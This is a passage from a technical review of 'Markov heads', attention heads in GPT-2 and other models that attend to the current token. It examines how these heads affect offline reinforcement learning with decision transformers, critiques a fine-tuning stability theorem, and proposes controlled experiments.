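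These scores are consistent with the idea that Markov heads help with control, because only the model that has them improves clearly. GPT-J still gained 4.2 points on Hopper-medium without them, so some other part of a pretrained model may help too. Finding out why GPT-2 has Markov heads requires comparing the models' weights rather than their scores.

### Why GPT-J might fail the weight test

A Markov head's query–key matrix must have an all-positive diagonal and a high ratio of diagonal to off-diagonal entries. GPT-J's dimensions make one of these conditions easier to meet and the other harder.

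GPT-J's larger heads make the threshold ratio of 8 easier to reach. When key weights are copied from random query weights, the ratio is about 10 with GPT-2 small's dimensions and about 20 with GPT-J's, because it grows with the square root of h, the length of each query. Reaching the threshold therefore requires a correlation of about 0.8 between query and key weights in GPT-2 small, but only about 0.4 in GPT-J.

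An all-positive diagonal is harder to achieve in GPT-J than in GPT-2 small because GPT-J is wider, so the matrix has 4,096 diagonal entries instead of 768. If each entry independently had a 0.1% chance of being negative, a head in GPT-2 small would have a 46% chance of passing, and a head in GPT-J would have less than a 2% chance. A GPT-J head could therefore favour the current token as strongly as a GPT-2 head and still fail because of a few slightly negative entries.

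Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the right threshold depends on the dimension. Their formula gives a lower bound for GPT-J of 6.5 if the dimension means the length of a query, or 9.3 if it means the width of the residual stream. They don't report ratios for individual heads in CLIP or GPT-J, so readers can't tell whether some heads fell just short of the threshold or none showed the pattern at all.

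A score that hardly depends on a model's size is

tr(A) / (√h ‖A‖)

where A is the query–key matrix and ‖A‖ its Frobenius norm. Since A has a rank of at most h, this score always lies between −1 and 1. Random weights copied from query to key give about 0.96 with GPT-2 small's dimensions and 0.97 with GPT-J's, and unrelated weights give about zero in both. It is a rescaled version of the comparison between trace and norm that Bao and colleagues use, and a few negative diagonal entries barely affect it.

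GPT-J also uses rotary encoding, so some of its heads may attend to the current token based on distance, as in Gemma 7B, and the weight test would not detect them.

GPT-J's layers also run attention and the feedforward network in parallel, while in GPT-2 the feedforward network's input includes the output of attention in the same layer. A first-layer head in GPT-2 that attends to the current token can therefore change that token's vector before the layer's feedforward network processes it. In GPT-J, only later layers can use the head's output, which makes such a head somewhat less useful.

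The training data seem a less likely explanation. GPT-J learned from the Pile, as did the two-layer model and the Pythia models, which all have current-token heads. Like GPT-J, the Pythia models use rotary encoding on a quarter of each query and run attention and feedforward networks in parallel. So neither the Pile nor this design prevents a model from attending to the current token. But nobody in these studies applied Zhao's weight test, so the Pythia models could still have no Markov heads.

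### Next-token prediction is also contrastive

Zhao and colleagues contrast CLIP's objective with next-token prediction, but the two losses have nearly the same form. Let hₜ be the final vector at position t and w_v the output vector of token v, which the model uses to score v as the next token. The next-token loss is

−log [ exp(hₜ · w_y) / Σᵥ exp(hₜ · w_v) ]

where y is the token that actually follows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, point out that this is a contrastive loss. Training pulls hₜ towards the output vector of the correct token and pushes it away from the others. In the text-to-image part of CLIP's loss, the caption's vector takes the place of hₜ, and the images in the batch take the place of the vocabulary.

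A next-token model is trained with a loss at every position, where the current token is usually a real word that helps a lot in predicting the next one. CLIP's loss uses the text encoder's output only at the end-of-text token, and that token is the same in every caption. Predicting the next word also often depends on just the last word or two, whereas distinguishing between images depends on the whole caption.

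Zhang, Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two sentences, one about a company merger and one about an operation, that could both end in "done". Just before that word, a next-token model can give both sentences nearly the same vector, because the same words are likely to follow. In their test, predicting the next token from a model's final vectors was 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate than predicting it from averages of its value vectors. The value averages did better at matching the first part of a long document with its continuation, a task that depends more on overall content.

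Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, split the next-token loss into two terms:

−hₜ · w_y + log Σᵥ exp(hₜ · w_v)

The first term rewards a high score for the right token, and the second keeps the model from scoring all tokens highly. With enough dimensions, the loss is lowest when hₜ · w_v equals the log probability of v given the preceding text, plus a constant that is the same for every v. This determines what the final vector must encode but not how the model computes it. Even if the prediction depends only on the current token, the residual stream can supply that token, as in the transformers that Makkuva and colleagues trained on first-order chains.

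Balestriero and LeCun also trained the same small text encoder, with 12 layers and 33 million parameters, on the same captions with different objectives. The captions came from Flickr30k, which has five for each image. Two versions learned to give similar vectors to paired texts, which were either two fragments of one caption or fragments of two captions for the same image. A third version predicted the next token. They then compared each text encoder with a separately trained image encoder by counting how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two had in common.

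| Training | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|
| Fragments of two captions for one image | 6.2% |
| Fragments of one caption | 4.7% |
| Next token | 4.2% |
| Next token, with two captions in each text | 4.3% |
| Chance | 1.0% |

Changing which texts formed a pair made more difference (4.7% to 6.2%) than switching from pairs of fragments to next-token prediction (4.7% to 4.2%). The labels "contrastive" and "next-token" may therefore be too coarse to explain what a model learns. But the experiment measured the encoders' outputs, so we can't tell whether their attention heads followed the same pattern. The next-token version also had a causal mask that the others lacked.

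Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *NITP*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on next-token prediction plus a second task, in which the final vector at position t had to predict a vector from the model's fourth layer. They kept the loss the same and changed only the position of the target vector. The average score on five tests rose from 21.1 to 23.6 when the target came from position t + 1, but fell to 18.8 when it came from position t.

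The model learned the same-position task almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.03, probably because the residual stream already carries the fourth layer's vector to the last layer. But making the final vector resemble the current token limits how it can represent the next one. This is a problem for a simple version of Zhao's argument, in which good prediction means retaining the current token. It is not evidence against current-token heads themselves, since a head can attend to "Barack" and write a vector that points towards "Obama".

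### Retraining a language model with a contrastive loss

Many systems for searching and sorting text start from a next-token model and fine-tune it contrastively, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If the contrastive objective discourages attention to the current token, that attention should decline during fine-tuning.

In *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings*, Roth, Rappensperger and colleagues (2025) placed each sentence in a prompt ending in "belongs to the following cluster:" and used the model's final vector at the colon as the sentence's embedding. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B this way raised its average clustering score from 46.8% to 53.9%. They also examined the colon's attention in the last layer for the sentence "a man is driving a car". The colon attended mostly to itself before fine-tuning, after about 100 steps and after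 much longer training.

The rest of its attention did change. After 100 steps, more of it went to "man", "driving" and "car" and less to the words of the prompt. With much longer training, this attention spread more evenly over the text and the embeddings got worse. The contrastive loss therefore redirected attention but left the current position's share largely unchanged.

Roth and colleagues say that attending to itself lets the final token preserve the context it has accumulated. The residual stream already preserves that context, so preservation alone cannot explain why the heads attend there. The heads may be transforming the context one last time. The colon, like CLIP's end marker, is the same for every sentence, but by the last layer its vector contains information from the whole text.

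The result shows that a contrastive objective can coexist with strong attention to the current position, but not that contrastive training would produce such attention from scratch. Much of the attention pattern may be left over from next-token training, since the best results came after only about 12,000 examples and fine-tuning kept the model's original weights fixed. It trained only small additions to the query, value and output weights and the feedforward network, and left the key weights unchanged.

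Some embedding models average the final vectors of all n tokens instead of using only the last one. Every position then receives a training signal:

∂L/∂zᵢ = (1/n) ∂L/∂m

where m is the average. This removes one of the differences between CLIP and a next-token model, but the signal is the same at every position, whereas next-token prediction gives each position its own target. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) suggests that attention in such models gathers information from other tokens and so moves all the vectors of a text closer to their average. Heads that attend only to the current token cannot contribute to that directly. If this explanation is right, averaging should favour other kinds of head, even though it trains every position.

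### How to isolate the objective

Comparing existing models could answer part of the question without new training. The four sizes of GPT-2 share their objective, training text, position encoding and head size, but their width ranges from 768 to 1,600. If Markov heads disappear in the larger ones, scale or matrix width is responsible. Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B were trained on the same text in the same order, but their query vectors have 64 and 256 dimensions, so comparing them would help show the effect of head size. For both comparisons, the trace score would be more reliable than a fixed threshold.

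Testing the objective itself requires training the same left-to-right encoder several times on the same captioned images, with the same starting weights. Four versions would separate the two main differences between CLIP and next-token prediction:

| | Score one position | Score every position |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare with the vocabulary** | predict only the caption's last word | ordinary next-token prediction |
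| **Compare with the images in the batch** | CLIP's objective | match every beginning of the caption with its image |

If current-token heads appear in both versions in the top row and in neither version below, predicting words produces them. If they appear only in the right-hand column, the cause is that training scores every position. A fifth version could use CLIP's objective but take the caption's vector from its last word, to test whether the unchanging end marker matters. All four training runs of the two-layer model produced exactly one current-token head, so a few runs per version might be enough to detect an effect of that kind.

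The captions would have to be long and contain repeated words. Otherwise, heads that match a token with its earlier copies would be useless in every version, and the experiment would miss the kind of Markov head that GPT-2 small has.

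## GPT-2 retrained for control tasks: where attention to the current state helps and where it hurts

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that earn rewards. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns only from recordings of earlier behavior. GPT-2 was a good starting point for this training, even though it had learned only from text. Zhao and colleagues studied why and concluded that GPT-2's three Markov heads (0.1, 0.5 and 0.10) are the main thing that carries over.

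### Control as a sequence

The decision transformer, introduced in 2021, treats control as sequence prediction. It turns a recording into

R̂₀, s₀, a₀, R̂₁, s₁, a₁, …

where sₜ is the state at step t (for a robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and aₜ is the action. R̂ₜ is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from step t to the end. New input layers convert each item into a vector as wide as the residual stream. The model reads the sequence up to R̂ₜ and sₜ and predicts aₜ, and training minimizes the squared error of this prediction. When the model controls a robot, the future rewards are unknown, so it receives a target return instead.

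The current token is therefore the current state when the model chooses an action. A first-layer head that attends only to this token ignores the return-to-go one position back and all earlier states. If every head in every layer did the same, the action would depend on the current state alone.

Whether this is a drawback depends on the task. If the state contains every position and speed, the laws of motion determine what each action will do, and earlier states add little. If the state leaves out something important, the model may have to infer it from the past.

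Heads that attend to similar vectors may also attend to recent states, and so focus less on the current state than the theorem about random embeddings suggests. A robot's state changes little from one step to the next, so consecutive states can have similar vectors. If the current state scores 20 with itself and 19 with the previous state, the previous state gets 37% as much attention as the current one.

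### Why researchers started from GPT-2

Recordings of control tasks are scarce compared with text, and decision transformers trained from scratch learn slowly. *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Reid, Yamada and Gu, 2022) therefore kept GPT-2's layers, gave them new inputs and outputs, and trained the result on recordings of the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100, the retrained GPT-2 averaged 80.1 over nine sets of recordings, compared with 74.7 for a decision transformer trained from scratch. It also trained in one to one and a half hours instead of about three.

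Reid and colleagues attributed the gain to language and recorded behavior both being naturally sequential. Their comparison with ImageGPT, which learned to predict the pixels of images in order, supports this. ImageGPT averaged only 3.7, although its early layers favored recent positions more strongly than GPT-2's did, so attending to recent positions is not enough to make a pretrained model useful for control.

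Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, argued that GPT-2 has information equivalent to context. The main evidence comes from models that could see only one time step. On Hopper, GPT-2 scored 81.3 and a randomly initialized model scored −0.3, averaged over two runs. This result is a problem for the Markov-head explanation, because GPT-2 can't have gained its advantage by ignoring earlier states when it had none to attend to.

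Takagi also placed a single pretrained layer in an otherwise random model and trained it on Hopper, again without any history. Every layer except the second sped up learning. The three known Markov heads are all in the first layer, so the other ten useful layers must have helped in some other way, or through Markov heads that nobody has looked for in those layers.

Takagi also ran GPT-2 with one 768-dimensional head per layer instead of twelve 64-dimensional heads. If the weights were otherwise the same, this replaced each layer's twelve query–key matrices with their sum, so the Markov heads no longer had separate attention patterns. GPT-2 still scored 79.5 on Hopper-medium with the usual history, compared with 67.7 for a model trained from scratch. However, the merged head may also favour the current token, because the trace of its matrix is the sum of the twelve original traces.

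Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023; not the Shi who removed BERT's attention diagonal) offered a third explanation in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, crediting a general ability to model sequences. Their system, LaMo, freezes GPT-2's weights and trains small additions to the query, key and value weights. These additions make up 0.7% of the transformer's parameters. LaMo helped most when recorded data was scarce. With 0.5% of the Walker2d-medium data, it scored 66.9 and a decision transformer trained from scratch scored 16.7. With all the data, the scores were 73.3 and 70.2.

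Shi and colleagues also pretrained a model on text with the words in random order. It did no worse than a model trained from scratch, but it did worse than LaMo on some tasks, so part of the benefit of pretraining seems to depend on word order.

### Pretraining on random sequences

*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests whether pretraining needs language. The study pretrained decision transformers on sequences from a random first-order Markov chain with 100 states, unrelated to robots or language, and then trained them on 12 sets of recordings, with 20 runs for each.

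| Pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Independent random tokens | 71.3 |
| First-order Markov chain | 73.6 |
| Second-order chain | 73.0 |
| Fifth-order chain | 71.8 |

Pretraining on the first-order chain worked better than pretraining on Wikipedia, with a quarter as many steps. This fits the idea that attention to the current token transfers, although Makkuva and colleagues' transformers learned such chains with almost no help from attention. Pretraining on independent tokens also beat Wikipedia. This is harder to explain, because no token helps predict the next one and so the data don't reward attention to the current token.

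The same study obtained a gain with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which uses a feedforward network without attention heads to estimate how good an action is in a given state. Pretraining this network to predict the next state in a random, artificial environment raised its average score from 78.0 to 84.9, and pretraining it on independent random data instead raised the score to 83.7. The study suggests that pretraining may simply make later training smoother. These results do not rule out an additional benefit from GPT-2's heads, because the study used small transformers and did not examine their attention.

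The way studies report scores also affects the apparent size of the gain. These are the results for Hopper-medium, the task on which Zhao and colleagues found the largest improvement:

| Study | Pretrained model | From scratch | Pretrained | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | GPT-2 | 67.6 | 79.1 | 3 |
| Takagi | GPT-2 | 67.7 | 79.5 | 2 |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-2, mostly frozen | 60.9 | 74.1 | 3 |
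| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-2 | 67.4 | 77.9 | 3 |
| *Pre-training with Synthetic Data* | small Wikipedia model | 58.2 | 58.4 | 20 |

GPT-2's gain of 10 to 13 points appears in four studies, so it is probably real. The evidence for the small Wikipedia model is less consistent. It scored 82.1 for Reid and colleagues, who stopped training early, and 58.4 in the synthetic-data study, which averaged the last four evaluations. Choosing the best moment to stop requires testing the model on the task itself, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

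### Better at walking, worse in mazes

Zhao and colleagues first compared attention patterns during training. Their GPT-2 model favoured recent positions after a few training steps, while a model trained from scratch needed many more to develop a similar pattern. The pattern therefore seems to help with the robot tasks, and GPT-2 starts closer to it.

To find out which heads mattered, they replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros and measured how far the predicted action moved:

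importance of head i = |ã − ã₋ᵢ|

Here ã is the normal action and ã₋ᵢ is the action without head i. Heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10 had the highest scores in the first layer on Hopper-medium. These scores show that the model relies on the heads, but not that the heads improve its actions, since a head that made every action worse could score just as high. The Markov heads were also important in the large maze, where Zhao and colleagues believe they do harm.

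In the maze tasks, a point has to travel from a random start to a goal. The model's input includes the positions of the point and the goal, but not the walls. The table shows the average number of steps taken to reach the goal, so lower is better. The convolutional model replaces attention with filters over nearby time steps. Zhao and colleagues propose the gate as a remedy.

| Model | Small maze | Medium maze | Large maze |
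|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 58 | 134 | 162 |
| Decision transformer from scratch | 56 | 159 | 195 |
| The same with a gate | 59 | 155 | 217 |
| Convolutional model from scratch | 54 | 236 | 288 |
| GPT-2 | 59 | 188 | 257 |
| GPT-2 with a gate | 55 | 146 | 203 |

In the large maze, GPT-2 took 32% more steps than the model trained from scratch. Zhao and colleagues explain that a model has to work out the maze's layout from its past movements, while Markov heads keep attention on the current state. The convolutional model's results support this explanation. It had the best average on the robot tasks (79.3, compared with 77.9 for GPT-2) and the worst results in the two larger mazes, as we would expect if local information is enough for walking but not for navigating a maze.

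CQL bases each action on the current state alone, yet it beat every transformer in the medium and large mazes, so these mazes do not require memory. If the layout stays the same between attempts, a model can store the walls in its weights during training. A decision transformer may still benefit from history, because it imitates recorded routes and its past states can reveal which route it is following. In that case, the difficulty comes from how decision transformers solve mazes, and the mazes are not a clean test of long-term memory.

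### A gate over the heads

The proposed remedy is a small trainable layer that decides how much each head contributes. For an input e, the layer computes one number per head, and softmax turns these into weights Gᵢ that sum to one:

output(e) = Σᵢ Gᵢ(e) · headᵢ(e)

With this gate, GPT-2's time in the large maze fell from 257 steps to 203, close to the 195 steps taken by the model trained from scratch. In the medium maze, GPT-2 with the gate did better than that model. The gate did not help a decision transformer without pretraining, so it appears to correct something specific to GPT-2's weights.

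Zhao and colleagues then varied how many past time steps the model received and recorded the total weight on the three Markov heads. An even split across all twelve heads would give these three a total of 0.25.

| Time steps visible | Large maze: steps taken | Large maze: Markov weight | Hopper-medium: score | Hopper-medium: Markov weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 236.3 | 0.397 | 77.1 | 0.505 |
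| 20 | 230.7 | 0.310 | 77.4 | 0.488 |
| 30 | 226.0 | 0.234 | 76.3 | 0.480 |
| 40 | 214.3 | 0.188 | 77.0 | 0.461 |
| 50 | 203.0 | 0.167 | 75.8 | 0.440 |

The weight on the Markov heads dropped by 58% in the maze but only 13% in Hopper, where it stayed well above an even split. This is good evidence that these heads are more useful for Hopper than for the maze. It is also consistent with Reid and colleagues' finding that tripling the history from 20 to 60 steps did not help on the robot tasks.

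The routes may have become shorter because of the longer history itself rather than the falling weight. The result of 203 also comes from the longest history. With 20 time steps the gated model took 231, and Zhao and colleagues do not specify how much history the other models in the comparison had.

The gate also reduces the total weight of the twelve heads. In an ordinary layer each head has a weight of 1, for a total of 12. With the gate the weights sum to 1, and the formula has no factor to compensate. Some of the improvement in the mazes could come from weakening all of GPT-2's first-layer heads relative to the residual stream. Testing a fixed gate that gives every head a weight of 1/12 would show how much.

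### Penalizing the Markov heads

The most direct test of the three heads adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = action error + 0.1 × (G₁ + G₅ + G₁₀)

This reduced the Markov heads' total weight on Hopper-medium from 0.488 to 0.184. The table shows scores on the robot tasks, using the same names as the comparison with CLIP and GPT-J.

| Task | GPT-2 with gate | With gate and penalty | From scratch with gate |
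|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 77.4 | 70.8 | 65.2 |
| Hopper, replay | 80.4 | 75.3 | 74.7 |
| Hopper, expert | 111.6 | 109.4 | 109.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 79.9 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Walker2d, replay | 77.0 | 71.5 | 70.5 |
| Walker2d, expert | 108.6 | 108.2 | 108.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 43.0 | 42.3 | 43.5 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 40.3 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.5 | 92.2 | 91.8 |
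| Average | 79.0 | 75.8 | 75.1 |

The penalty removed most of the advantage over training from scratch. Each score averages only three runs, but the 6.6-point drop on Hopper-medium is large compared with the reported spread of about 1 point. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d-expert, the differences are under a point, so those tasks provide little evidence of whether the penalty matters.

The experiment lacks a control that penalizes three other heads. Penalizing any three heads that the model relies on might do similar damage. The scores may also have dropped because the other nine heads became too strong. Because the weights sum to one, taking weight from the Markov heads raised the total of the other nine from 0.512 to 0.816.

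The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the heads from that of the rest of GPT-2. A cleaner test would copy only the query and key weights of the three heads into an otherwise random model. The reverse test would reset those weights in GPT-2 and keep everything else. If the transfer comes from the Markov heads, the first model should improve on the robot tasks and get worse in the mazes, and the second should do the opposite.

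### Does the pattern survive fine-tuning?

The argument about mazes assumes that training can't simply turn a Markov head into something more useful. Zhao and colleagues support this with Theorem 4.5, which guarantees that a Markov matrix remains a Markov matrix for a certain number of training steps.

Let B be the largest possible gradient of any entry of the query–key matrix A, and η the highest learning rate. If each step changes an entry by at most ηB, then after K steps no entry has moved by more than m = KηB. The diagonal stays positive as long as m is smaller than its smallest entry. For the other condition, let D be the average size of the diagonal entries and F that of the others. In the worst case, the ratio falls to

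(D − m) / (F + m)

This is still above the threshold r if m < (D − rF)/(r + 1). The number of safe steps is therefore

K < (D − rF) / ((r + 1)ηB)

or the smallest diagonal entry divided by ηB, whichever is lower.

Zhao and colleagues give a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, gradients of around 10⁻⁶ and off-diagonal entries of around 0.01. Head 0.1 has a ratio of 23.61, so D is about 0.236. With r = 8, the formula gives a guarantee of about 170 million steps, and with the older threshold of 20 it gives 17 million. Fine-tuning took 100,000 steps. The guarantee would be too short to cover it only if the smallest diagonal entry were below 0.00001.

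This calculation holds for plain gradient descent, but Zhao and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradients. Adam changes each weight by roughly

η × (average gradient) / √(average squared gradient)

If a weight's gradient stays at 10⁻⁶, the fraction equals 1 and the weight moves by 10⁻⁴ per step. Plain gradient descent would move it by 10⁻¹⁰, a million times less. The proof mentions Adam but leaves out this rescaling. Including it cuts the guarantee from 170 million steps to about 170.

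Even 170 is too many, because Adam updates W_Q and W_K rather than their product. Each entry of A is a sum of 64 products of a query weight and a key weight. For D to be about 0.24, these weights must have a typical size of about 0.06, or an average absolute value of around 0.05. If every weight moves by 10⁻⁴ in the worst direction, an entry of A changes by about

10⁻⁴ × 64 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.00064

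per step. The guarantee then lasts about 27 steps at the full learning rate. Zhao and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10,000 steps. If it rose in a straight line, the guarantee would cover roughly the first 700 steps, less than 1% of the training. The theorem therefore does not support their conclusion that fine-tuning can never turn a Markov head into another kind of head. Even with plain gradient descent, it would cover only a limited number of steps.

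The pattern can persist after the guarantee no longer holds, because real updates do not all push in the most damaging direction. The measurements are better evidence than the guarantee. Heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10 still met both conditions after fine-tuning, and attention maps showed a strong focus on the last input before and after. Fine-tuning did change the weights, though, and heads 0.3 and 0.4 lost their all-positive diagonals.

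Takagi's results also make it plausible that the Markov heads persist through retraining. GPT-2's weights changed little over 100,000 steps with Adam at the same peak learning rate, although the early layers, where these heads are, changed more than the rest.

It is less clear which weights could change during training. Zhao and colleagues describe their GPT-2 model as an implementation of LaMo, which freezes the original weights, but elsewhere write that they fine-tuned all parameters. If the original weights were frozen, it is less surprising that the three heads kept their pattern. When they trained only the input layers and feedforward networks, the model needed 286 steps in the large maze, compared with 257 when they also trained the attention weights. Training the attention weights therefore helped somewhat, even though the pattern in those heads remained.

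### Later results with larger models

*DecisionLLM* (2026) reports the opposite result on Maze2D, another set of tasks in which a point moves through a maze. A pretrained language model earned higher returns and learned more steadily than the same model with random starting weights. The comparison may favor the pretrained model, because a large transformer is hard to train from scratch on limited recordings. Reid and colleagues had already found that decision transformers trained from scratch tended to score lower as they grew, while pretrained ones improved.

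Pretrained language models are still used for control. *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends LaMo's approach to many tasks at once and uses the language model to generate extra training data.

But a pretrained decision-maker may account for only part of such a system's success. *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. The full system, built on a pretrained language model with 1 billion parameters, scored 1,292.5, compared with 1,103.5 for an earlier method. A decision transformer with 0.6 million parameters, trained from scratch and paired with CLIP's text encoder, scored 1,218.2, achieving 61% of the full system's improvement over the earlier method. A frozen random network the same size as the language model,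 with small trainable additions, scored 916.8. Pretraining clearly matters when most of the weights are frozen, but a small model that can train all its weights achieves much of the improvement without any pretrained attention heads for choosing actions.
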